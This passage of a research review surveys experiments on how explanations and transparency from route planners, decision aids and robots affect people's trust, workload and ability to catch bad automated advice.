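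Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found nearly the opposite in a study of software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. A full explanation of an action lists everything that led to it, while a contrastive explanation gives only the reasons for choosing it over one alternative. For example, if an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen, the full explanation has six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow someone else's card has two items, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own.

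Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Winikoff analyzed 104 responses from people who had received full explanations, shorter contrastive explanations or none. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (on a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 and 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone). In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people with no explanation. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or too complex.

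Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. In the 2020 experiment, everyone saw all seven versions, so a short list looked incomplete next to a full one. Winikoff gave each person only one kind, as a real system would, so readers could judge its length only by their own patience. The studies also added different kinds of detail, one adding more steps and the other more reasons. Winikoff's participants might also have found things in a longer explanation to disagree with. That could be useful if the system were sometimes wrong, but the systems in the study behaved correctly, so the extra doubt was a mistake. Like the route study, Winikoff's study varied the explanation while keeping the behavior the same, but it contained no errors to catch.

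### Explanations that help people improve a plan

Explanations have helped people most clearly when the task was to improve a plan instead of approving or rejecting it. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, studied problems in which not all the goals could be achieved together. In one, a parent had an afternoon to drive children to soccer and music lessons, do the shopping and help grandma with her shopping. Participants selected some goals, and the planner found a plan that met them. Half of the participants could then ask why the plan did not meet another goal. The system might answer that going shopping before sports would mean missing the music lesson, or that the extra goal could be met too.

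Each of three tasks had 40 participants: the parent's afternoon, package deliveries with limited fuel, and a Mars rover with limited power and time. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a larger bonus for a higher total. The planner did not take the points into account, so its plans could usually be improved.

People who could ask questions tended to find better combinations of goals. Their advantage was largest in the parent's afternoon task. It appeared after about 12 minutes in the delivery task and lasted only for about the first 21 minutes in the rover task, where it was greater among people who had already used the tool in an earlier task. People who could ask questions were also more satisfied with their results in most comparisons, but only slightly more confident that they knew which goals were compatible. This is the opposite of the usual worry that explanations raise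 confidence without improving performance.

The answers probably helped because each gave the participant a fact they could use immediately. Without them, people had to discover conflicts by ticking goals and seeing whether the planner could find a plan. The planner always met the ticked goals whenever it could, and an algorithm had worked out every conflict in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to bad plans or wrong explanations.

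The researchers' exclusions may also have exaggerated the benefit. They dropped 11 of the 50 people in the group with explanations for never asking a question, but only two of the 36 in the other group, for not completing the task meaningfully. If the people who never asked a question were also less motivated, dropping them would raise their group's average even if the explanations were useless. However, most of the exclusions were in the delivery task, and none were in the parent's afternoon task, where the advantage was largest.

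Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, followed this up by testing whether a language model could make the explanations more useful. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to solve a harder version of the parent's afternoon planning problem, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts among them. About half chose questions from a fixed list and got templated answers. The others could ask in their own words, and GPT-4.1-mini turned the computed conflicts into conversational replies.

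The conversational group found the explanations significantly more helpful, both for improving plans and for making the task easier. But their plans were only slightly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 compared with 20.5 for the other group. Given the spread of scores, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of almost two. The study had no group without explanations because the researchers relied on the earlier study to show that explanations help.

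This study also introduced a new source of error, since a language model can misstate a conflict that the algorithm computed correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the participants' questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its answers were accurate, so nobody knows how many participants received a wrong explanation or whether any of them noticed.

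### Experts at sea and writers checking a draft

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, who may miss errors that a professional would see. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, instead recruited four experienced ship's officers. In four simulated encounters with other vessels, a collision avoidance system proposed a maneuver and the officer accepted or declined it. The display showed the proposed route alongside the original route and an alternative, with a short explanation of why the system chose the proposed one.

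The officers reported that the comparisons helped them understand the system's goals. They found the comparisons most valuable in encounters with several vessels, but the comparisons could also increase their workload. The study had only four participants, too few to measure how often officers accept a bad maneuver. It also assumed perfect data on the other vessels' positions, which rules out one of the most likely causes of a bad maneuver at sea.

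The method for producing these comparisons is biased toward the system's own route. The system gives each route separate penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation, and changing speed or course. Its explanation reports only the penalty on which its own route has the largest advantage, and never mentions where the alternative is better. An officer would therefore see a favorable comparison even if the system had weighed the penalties badly, and would learn about the drawbacks only by studying the routes. Showing the alternative's biggest advantage as well would take one more line on the display.

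Another approach is to keep the explanation the same and make people think about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI system for writing tasks such as analyzing product reviews. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the output was ready, some participants had to answer short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some both and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, and adding the other questions didn't help further. But participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

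## Experiments on supervising route planners that show their reasoning

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments in which a route planner gives bad advice a fixed share of the time. They measure how much of that advice people accept, a test that planning researchers mostly have not run. They also vary how much the planner reveals, often across three or more levels. Most of this work is military. An operator supervises one or more uncrewed vehicles, the planner proposes a route or picks a vehicle for a mission, and the operator accepts or rejects the proposal.

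### Three levels of transparency

Researchers in this field call the amount that a system reveals its transparency. Many of them grade it with a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. As Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, explains, the model builds on a theory of how people keep track of a situation. A fighter pilot first notices three enemy aircraft, then works out what their formation means, and then anticipates what they will do. A display can support each of these steps:

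- Level 1 shows the system's goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, such as constraints, risks and trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain it is.

In experiments the levels are usually cumulative, so each one lengthens the explanation and also adds a new kind of information. If people do better at a higher level, either change could be the cause. At the top level, some researchers added predicted outcomes, others added statements of uncertainty, and one group added the age of the planner's information. Chen and colleagues suggested that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result, rather than all three levels.

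### The RoboLeader convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the two experiments that come closest to testing the worry about long explanations. In each, 60 people recruited through a university guided a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city. A planning program called RoboLeader suggested six route changes for them to judge in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong. At the same time, they watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from a commander and answered questions about the situation.

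Everyone received enough information to catch the wrong suggestions and choose the right route without RoboLeader. Icons on the map marked hazards on the planned route, such as dense fog, and the commander sent messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Someone who accepted a wrong suggestion had therefore missed or ignored information on the screen.

The researchers assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's message. The first only recommended changing the route. The second also gave the reason, for example dense fog in the area. The third also gave how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, such as one, four or six hours. The third version contained no prediction or statement of uncertainty, so it does not match level 3 of Chen and colleagues' model.

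In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the route RoboLeader proposed. The second and third versions of the message were much longer than in the first experiment, listing every hazard on both routes and how RoboLeader had weighed each one.

The table shows average results. Trust is a questionnaire score on a scale from 12 to 84. The measure d′ shows how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, and c measures their bias toward accepting or rejecting them, with negative values indicating a bias toward accepting. Both are approximate because they were calculated for this report from the group averages.

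| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | d′ | c | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 58.6 |
| 1: with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 54.4 |
| 1: with reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 61.6 |
| 2: suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
| 2: with reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 51.8 |
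| 2: with reasons and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, a short reason helped people catch errors. It cut how often they accepted wrong suggestions by about two thirds (p = 0.001) and hardly changed how many right suggestions they rejected. One likely cause is that the reason showed them what to check. A person who reads "dense fog" can look for the commander's latest message about fog, whereas a recommendation alone doesn't show which message matters.

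Adding the age of the report undid about 70% of that gain. The average number of wrong suggestions people accepted rose from 1.14 to 2.65 (p = 0.016), which was not significantly different from the average for people who saw no reason. Results varied widely between people. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight were in the group that saw no reason. The groups were also small, so a few inattentive people could change an average considerably.

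That result seems to conflict with an idea from the theory of explanation, that a reader needs to know when someone last confirmed the facts behind a plan. People did worse when RoboLeader told them this. But a report's age did not show how confident the system was, and a four-hour-old report of fog may or may not still hold. People could tell from the commander's messages whether it did, and the report's age could distract from those messages. Wright and colleagues think the ambiguity of the report's age led people to defer to RoboLeader.

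People trusted RoboLeader least when it gave only a short reason for its advice, which was also when they used it best. They trusted it most when it also showed the age of the report. Only the difference in trust between these two groups was significant (p = 0.029). Adding the report's age to the reason therefore raised both trust and the acceptance of bad advice, as critics fear, but giving a short reason instead of none did not have this effect.

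### Were people overloaded or inattentive?

Wright and colleagues suggest that people in the first experiment who saw no reasoning accepted wrong suggestions because they were not thinking hard about them, while those who saw the most reasoning did so because they were overwhelmed. They base this partly on their analysis of where people looked on the screen, in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017).

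Other measures support the second half of this account weakly at best. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw the age of the report felt less hurried than people who saw only the reason (46 against 62 out of 100) and less frustrated (34 against 49). *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ambiguous information increased effort, but its full results show almost the same effort ratings, 71 with the reason alone and 72 with the age added. Pupils widen under mental strain, but the average pupil was slightly narrower in people who saw the age (3.46 mm) than in those who saw only the reason (3.56 mm). Neither pupil size nor the number and length of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) differed significantly between the groups, and only 12 people in each had usable eye data.

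People who feel less hurried while making more mistakes don't seem overloaded. They may have believed that RoboLeader was handling the route properly. People who saw the age of the report also scored higher on questions about their surroundings than those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they paid less attention to the route and more to the camera feeds. The researchers' explanation of the eye movements could still be right, since workload ratings depend on what people notice about themselves, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

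### When the map shows more

In the second experiment, people who saw no reason or saw the age of the report accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, while those who saw a reason alone accepted only slightly fewer. But all three groups also rejected about four times as many right suggestions, and their average scores across all 18 decisions fell from 14.1–15.7 to 13.2–13.4.

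The groups that saw no reasons give the cleanest comparison because their message was equally minimal in both experiments and only the map differed. Their wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 to 1.00, while their wrong rejections rose from 0.85 to 3.75. Their d′ barely changed, but c shifted from strongly favoring acceptance to slightly favoring rejection. The extra hazards on the map made people more suspicious of RoboLeader without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) likewise found that more background information led to more rejections at every level of reasoning, although it did not change complacent acceptance among people who saw a reason alone.

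Both leanings have a sensible motive. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the planned one, so anyone who believed this could accept a doubtful suggestion and lose little. In the second, participants could see that the proposed route had its own hazards. Some of what the researchers call complacency in the first experiment may therefore have been reasonable, though participants who saw the reason showed that a better choice was available.

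In the second experiment, the reasons no longer helped. Wrong acceptances were 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 in the three groups, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The reasons may have stopped helping because the map now showed much of the same information or because the messages had become longer, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Trust hardly differed between the groups.

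The longest message may also have made people worse at spotting threats on the camera feeds. In the second experiment, people who saw the age of the report spotted about 40 threats, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons, a difference on the edge of significance (p = 0.052). Measuring only the route decisions would have missed this. Reasons also slowed people a little, from about 10.9 to 12.5 seconds per decision, although the shorter messages in the first experiment had caused no measurable delay.

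Some participants also benefited more than others from RoboLeader's reasons. Before the second experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they rely on automation. The less reliant half caught more wrong suggestions than the more reliant half when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. Apparently, only people inclined to check used the reasons. Scores on the same questionnaire predicted nothing in the first experiment, so the result needs to be replicated.

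### Choosing among several uncrewed vehicles

In a related set of experiments, the operator commands a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles, and the system recommends which to send. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) showed operators two plans at a time, and the system recommended the first. The basic display showed only the plans. A second added the system's reasoning about speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. A third also marked uncertainties, with a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and a faded vehicle icon.

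The figures below come from Bhaskara's review. Those for the basic display are derived from the gains she reports, and d′ and c are again calculated from averages.

| What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

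Showing the agent's reasoning improved people's acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice by about the same amount. When the display also showed uncertainty, people accepted right advice only two points more often but rejected wrong advice 14 points more often. Decision time and workload did not change. People also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plainest. Trust and error detection rose together in this experiment, so the higher trust was not a sign of a problem.

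This contradicts the RoboLeader result, where the fullest display was worse than the middle one. In Mercado and colleagues' study, the extra information was about a specific uncertainty, fog's effect on speed, which the operator could weigh against the plan. Given an age in hours, the reader has to work out what it makes uncertain. Bhaskara notes that the explanations were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a careful reader can find the evidence against a bad recommendation in its explanation.

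Other studies from the same period show that giving people a system's predictions and uncertainty does not reliably help them. Bhaskara describes a 2015 route-planning experiment in which people directed a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the system gave its reasoning than when it showed only basic information, but their fuel use rose again when it also forecast what each route would use. In another experiment, people understood an autonomous squad member best when it showed its predictions, and adding its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

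### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since run the largest series of such experiments, in which each person makes many more decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose which of two vehicles to send, based on how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could spot it. These factors had different weights, and weather and other conditions changed the figures. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After every mission, the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

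For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each goal. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each goal, a bar chart of the aid's calculated scores, and the conditions the aid had considered. Because the fuller display combined all three transparency levels, the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference.

With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity (d′) rose because they did better on right advice, and their response bias (c) shifted toward agreeing. Looking at d′ alone would mislead here, because it can rise even when people catch no more errors.

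The errors were still visible in the display. When the aid failed to consider a condition, the condition's symbol was missing from the bar chart, and when the aid miscalculated, the number on the chart was wrong. But people could notice this only by comparing the chart with the symbols on the map. The labels "better" and "poorer" and the green border around the winning bar were quicker to read, but they came from the same faulty calculation and could agree with the wrong recommendation. The explanations that Mercado and colleagues used were accurate, whereas this one repeated the planner's mistake. No experiment seems to have tested this difference directly, but it would explain why their display exposed bad advice and this one mostly made advice look better supported.

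The researchers also planted similar errors, too small to change the answer, in a tenth of the missions where the aid was right. Anyone who rejected the advice after spotting a mistake would have been wrong in those missions. This is realistic, since a plan can still work despite a small error, but it also made it harder to detect errors using the fuller display.

Two other experiments from Loft's group also found that people made more accurate decisions but were more inclined to agree. The 2024 paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency did harm. People who saw more information rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

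People did catch more errors when they expected them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability blocks, where the researchers suspect that people did not look closely enough. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which people put in the effort only when they think an error is likely enough. It also suggests that in everyday use, people will study what a planner shows them less as the planner improves.

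### Confidence displays, time pressure and choosing how much to see

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The researchers told them in advance that "highly confident" meant the aid was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The display had no overall effect. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students who saw the display rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so it made them more likely to reject recommendations without making them better at judging which were wrong. They also decided more slowly and found the work harder on these missions.

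The fuller display did not help participants make better use of the confidence label either. The researchers had expected a low-confidence warning to send people to that display to look for the mistake. If it did, the display did not help them find it.

Confidence displays have worked where low confidence was a stronger sign of error. The paper contrasts its result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, whose decision aid was right 89% of the time when confident and only 25% when not. Those pilots followed fewer wrong recommendations, and some reported always doing the opposite of low-confidence advice, which works when such advice is usually wrong. In Loft's experiment even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so a person with no view of their own should have followed it either way.

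People may need time to benefit from an explanation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and felt more burdened. A more detailed display improved accuracy and raised trust, but it did not make up for the lost time. Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information.

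People could also ask for detail only when they want it. In two experiments, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose the fuller display mission by mission. They chose it for 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, and did no better than people with a fixed display. Making the decisions riskier did not change how often people asked for detail. That is a problem for the cost-benefit account, which predicts more checking as the possible loss grows, although losses in a simulation are not real. The fixed fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate.

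### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers have become more favorable toward transparency as studies have accumulated. In 2017 Bhaskara found only five studies. She concluded that showing operators the planner's reasoning generally helped them, that further information did not reliably add to the benefit and sometimes reduced it, and that transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload. She found the results on trust inconsistent and noted that almost none of the studies had measured whether operators understood the system better, which is how transparency was supposed to help.

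Later reviews, including ones by Bhaskara and others in 2020 and van de Merwe and colleagues in 2022 and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, covered far more studies. Loft's group summarized them in 2024 as showing that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 when they pooled their own group's experiments on uncrewed vehicles. Overall, the fuller display improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced perceived workload and raised trust, even though accuracy had not improved in their latest experiments.

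These are good reasons to show operators some reasoning, and the pooled result deserves more weight than any single experiment. But accuracy in these summaries combines accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice, and because most of the experiments made the planner right more often than wrong, agreeing more often also raises the score. Where researchers separately reported how often operators rejected bad advice, the results vary much more. Rejection rates improved with each addition in Mercado and colleagues' study, improved and then worsened in the first RoboLeader experiment, stayed flat in the 2024 experiment and fell in Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 study.

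Most participants were novices recruited through universities, and their training was short. It took about an hour and a half for RoboLeader, and in the 2024 experiment it was a 20-minute presentation, 20 practice missions and brief instructions for each display. According to the 2024 paper, several studies of trained people in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plant control, supervision of automated driving and ship navigation, have generally supported transparency as well. Professionals know more about what a bad route looks like, so they have more to check a stated reason against. But they have also usually seen their equipment work for years, and in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment the fuller display did not help people catch the reliable aid's mistakes.

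## Experiments on robots that explain their behavior

In the convoy and uncrewed-vehicle experiments, researchers measured how much bad advice people accepted. Robot researchers have more often asked people only how much they trust the robot. The clearest exception is an experiment with a simulated reconnaissance mission, in which a faulty robot sometimes sent its human partner into danger.

### A scout with a faulty camera

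In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had 202 people search a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and chemical weapons and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and forced the team to start again. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off. Once inside, the person found out whether the robot had been right.

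The robot chose its advice using a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. It could not see the true state of the town, s, so it kept a belief b(s), the probability it assigned to each possible state, and updated it with every sensor reading. It then gave the advice with the highest expected reward, which accounted for both the person's health and the time taken.

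An explanation puts one part of this calculation into a ready-made sentence. For example, the robot can state the chance of injury for someone who enters without gear, which is

Pr(injury) = Σ b(s) × Pr(injury | s, no gear)

summed over all states s. Other sentences give its confidence in the verdict, its sensor readings, or how often it expects a sensor to fail. Such explanations match the robot's calculation, but they also inherit its mistakes. A robot that overrates its camera will overstate its confidence too.

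One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Its chemical sensor and microphone worked normally. Each person dealt with only one robot and one type of message. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| Message | Words in the paper's example | Trust (1–7) | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
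|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 12 | 4.31 | 72% | 78% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Verdict, chemical sensor, camera, advice about gear | 61 | 4.28 | 74% | 81% | 59% | 0.6 |
| Verdict, chemical sensor, camera, microphone | 46 | 6.07 | 87% | 91% | 34% | 1.8 |
| Verdict and confidence | 19 | 6.15 | 92% | 96% | 28% | 2.3 |

The last three columns are rough estimates based on the group averages and an assumed robot error rate of one in six. Wang, Pynadath and Hill report that rate in a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*.

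The longest message changed neither trust nor decisions. It included the camera's report, but the camera could miss gunmen, so a report of no gunmen didn't show that a building was safe. The microphone gave people a second source to compare with the camera, so hostile voices in a building that appeared empty were a reason to put on gear. The one-sentence message giving the robot's confidence also warned people, because the confidence figure fell when the robot's sensors disagreed. These two useful messages did not differ significantly on any measure.

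People followed 74% of the robot's advice when it gave only its verdict and 85% when it added a confidence figure, but the difference was not significant. With the confidence figure, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, an improvement that the overall rates don't show.

Trust rose along with error detection, but it no longer reflected how reliable the robot was. With the confidence figure, people trusted the faulty robot (6.15) about as much as the perfect one (6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. Trusting a faulty robot that much is reasonable only if its warnings let people know when to ignore it. People who saw the confidence figure also felt they understood the robot's decision-making much better (5.51 against 3.66 out of 7), although they could not have learned from a percentage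 that the camera was broken.

Some features of the study may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers added the microphone and confidence messages in a second round, after the first round showed no improvement, so the groups took part at different times. They also dropped 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If those people were less careful than the rest, the explanation groups would look better than they should. People also learned after every building whether the robot had been right, so they could work out which confidence levels to ignore. The companion paper reports the same averages for the conditions the two papers share, so it is not a replication.

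### Watching a robot while playing a game

People who trust a robot should watch it less, and how much they watch it is easier to observe than trust itself. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to monitor a small robot as it crossed a map on the table beside them. Meanwhile, they played Snake, a video game that is hard to play while looking away. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person saw three maps, and the robot made one error on each of two maps.

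On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost fewer lives, which suggests they were watching the robot less. The difference had disappeared by the third map. The evidence is thin because the differences on individual maps were not statistically significant, although the overall pattern was.

The explanation had no effect on how quickly people reported an error. They were generally fast and accurate with or without it, so it seems to have freed some attention without making them worse at catching errors. But the task may have been too easy to reveal any harm. Each run lasted about a minute and had at most one error, and everyone knew which squares to watch. Looking away would be much riskier for someone who has to notice any kind of mistake.

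Trust ratings fell when the robot made an error but did not depend on the explanation, so a survey alone would have missed the change in how people divided their attention. *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation* (Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter, 2022) reports a later experiment that compared several types of explanation. Explanations helped people predict the robot's path, and concise ones that needed no mental rearranging reduced attention to the robot the most. The study measured predictions, attention and ratings, but not whether people who watched the robot less also missed more errors.

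### Following a robot out of a building

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues directly tested the effect of explanation length in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. In a simulated office, a robot led each participant to a meeting room, taking a pointless figure-eight around some cubicles on the way. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other.

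In an earlier experiment without any message, 12% of people followed the robot. Nayyar and colleagues gave four groups of about 60 people different messages. When the robot only asked people to follow it, 22% did. When it added "because I am a robot", an empty reason modeled on the copying-machine study, 25% followed, and with "because I am an emergency robot", 32% did. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% followed, and only this message did significantly better than the bare request. The empty reason added little, as the copying-machine results would suggest for a high-stakes request.

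The robot's claim about the closest exit was false because both exits were equally far away. Although people could not check the claim before deciding, and the robot had just got lost on the way to a meeting, the claim doubled the number who followed it.

In a second experiment, 116 people heard either the short claim about the closest exit or a much longer message, which added that the robot knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. After the short message 42% followed the robot, compared with 39% after the long one (p = 0.678). The groups were small, so the extra length could have lowered the share who followed by as much as about 22 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 14. The long message also added about 7.5 seconds to the time people took to leave, which was usually 30 to 37 seconds in the first experiment.

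The length of the explanation did not measurably change whether people followed the robot. The experiment could not show whether length affects people's ability to spot bad advice, because both exits were equally good and nobody could make a wrong choice. A version in which the robot sometimes pointed toward the fire would test that.

### Explaining a failure or warning of one

Many robot explanations come after a failure. The robot has already stopped and reported the problem, so the person doesn't have to detect it but does have to work out its cause and a remedy.

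Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 non-experts simulations of a kitchen robot that failed to move an object. Some people saw no explanation, while others learned which action had failed, why it had failed, which step the robot had last completed, or a combination of these. People who learned the reason got better at identifying the cause than people who learned only the failed action (p = 0.014). The evidence that adding the last completed step helps is weaker, because the significant comparisons are with people who saw no explanation. The test also favored explanations that gave the reason, since one saying the object "is hidden from view" states the cause people were asked to identify. Das and colleagues also trained a program to write the explanations. It was right about 82% of the time on average in an unfamiliar office, but they did not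 report whether people noticed when it was wrong.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured what people did. In the study, 55 people helped a real robot arm put household objects on a shelf, and the robot was set up to fail with some of the objects. The shortest explanation stated the failed action and asked for help ("Place it for me"). The middle one added the cause. The longest also mentioned the last successful step and made the request more specific, for example by asking the person to use the part of the shelf that the robot couldn't reach.

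The value of detail depended on the failure:

- When the robot could not pick up an object, everyone managed to help, whatever the explanation.
- When it could not place an object, 2 of 11 people succeeded in the first round with the shortest explanation and 20 of 33 with the longest. Many of the others probably used the upper shelf, which was in easy reach but wrong.
- When an object was too heavy to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the shortest explanation, 6 of 11 with the middle one and 32 of 33 with the longest.

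Khanna and colleagues interpret the dip at the middle level as a sign that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a remedy. But each group had 11 people, and the gap between the shortest and middle explanations is only three people. Success differed significantly between the three levels while satisfaction with the explanations did not, so asking people how they liked the explanations would not have shown which one worked.

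A robot can also check its assumptions as it works and report a broken one before it acts. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with explaining failures afterwards, using videos of a robot collecting screws for gearbox kits while an experimenter sabotaged the job. Each of 186 people saw one video in which the robot only announced that it had failed, one in which it explained afterwards which step had failed, and one in which it warned of a broken assumption beforehand.

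| | Bare announcement | Failed step, afterwards | Broken assumption, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause named: screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause named: screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause named: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Confidence in the named cause (1–7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |

The warning raised trust, confidence and accuracy. The explanation afterwards also raised trust and confidence significantly, but it helped people much less in identifying the cause, and it could be misleading. People who heard it learned that detection had failed, and when the bin was empty, 52% of them wrongly concluded that it contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% after the bare announcement.

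The warning came earlier and also gave the real cause, so the study cannot show whether the timing or the cause helped. A robot could presumably give the same cause after failing and help people just as much. This type of monitoring could still help when a plan rests on a false assumption, such as that a door on a hospital route is unlocked. But programmers have to anticipate the assumption, and the experiment included no failure that the robot overlooked.

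### Plausibility as a cue

People who cannot verify an explanation can still judge whether it sounds believable. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 292 people to imagine that a stranger or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. In every version, the explanation was that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. People found this fairly plausible from a human (5.45 out of 7) but not from a robot (2.75).

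People who found the explanation less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to accept the cookie. They apparently judged the explanation against what they knew about the speaker, rather than simply responding to being given a reason. However, the researchers did not vary plausibility independently, and people rated it only after deciding about the cookie, so some who refused may have rated the explanation less plausible to justify their choice.

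People who judge a plan by how plausible its explanation sounds can catch only flaws that make the explanation sound strange. They would doubt a robot that claims to have eaten cookies, but "the main corridor is blocked" sounds just as reasonable the day after workmen have cleared it.

People may also judge a robot's other abilities by the quality of its explanations. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, put 232 people in a simulated self-driving car whose explanations sometimes contained errors. The errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving, although the driving was identical. Good explanations could also make people too lenient toward bad driving, but this experiment can't show whether they do because the driving didn't vary.

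### Having an explanation and having more of one

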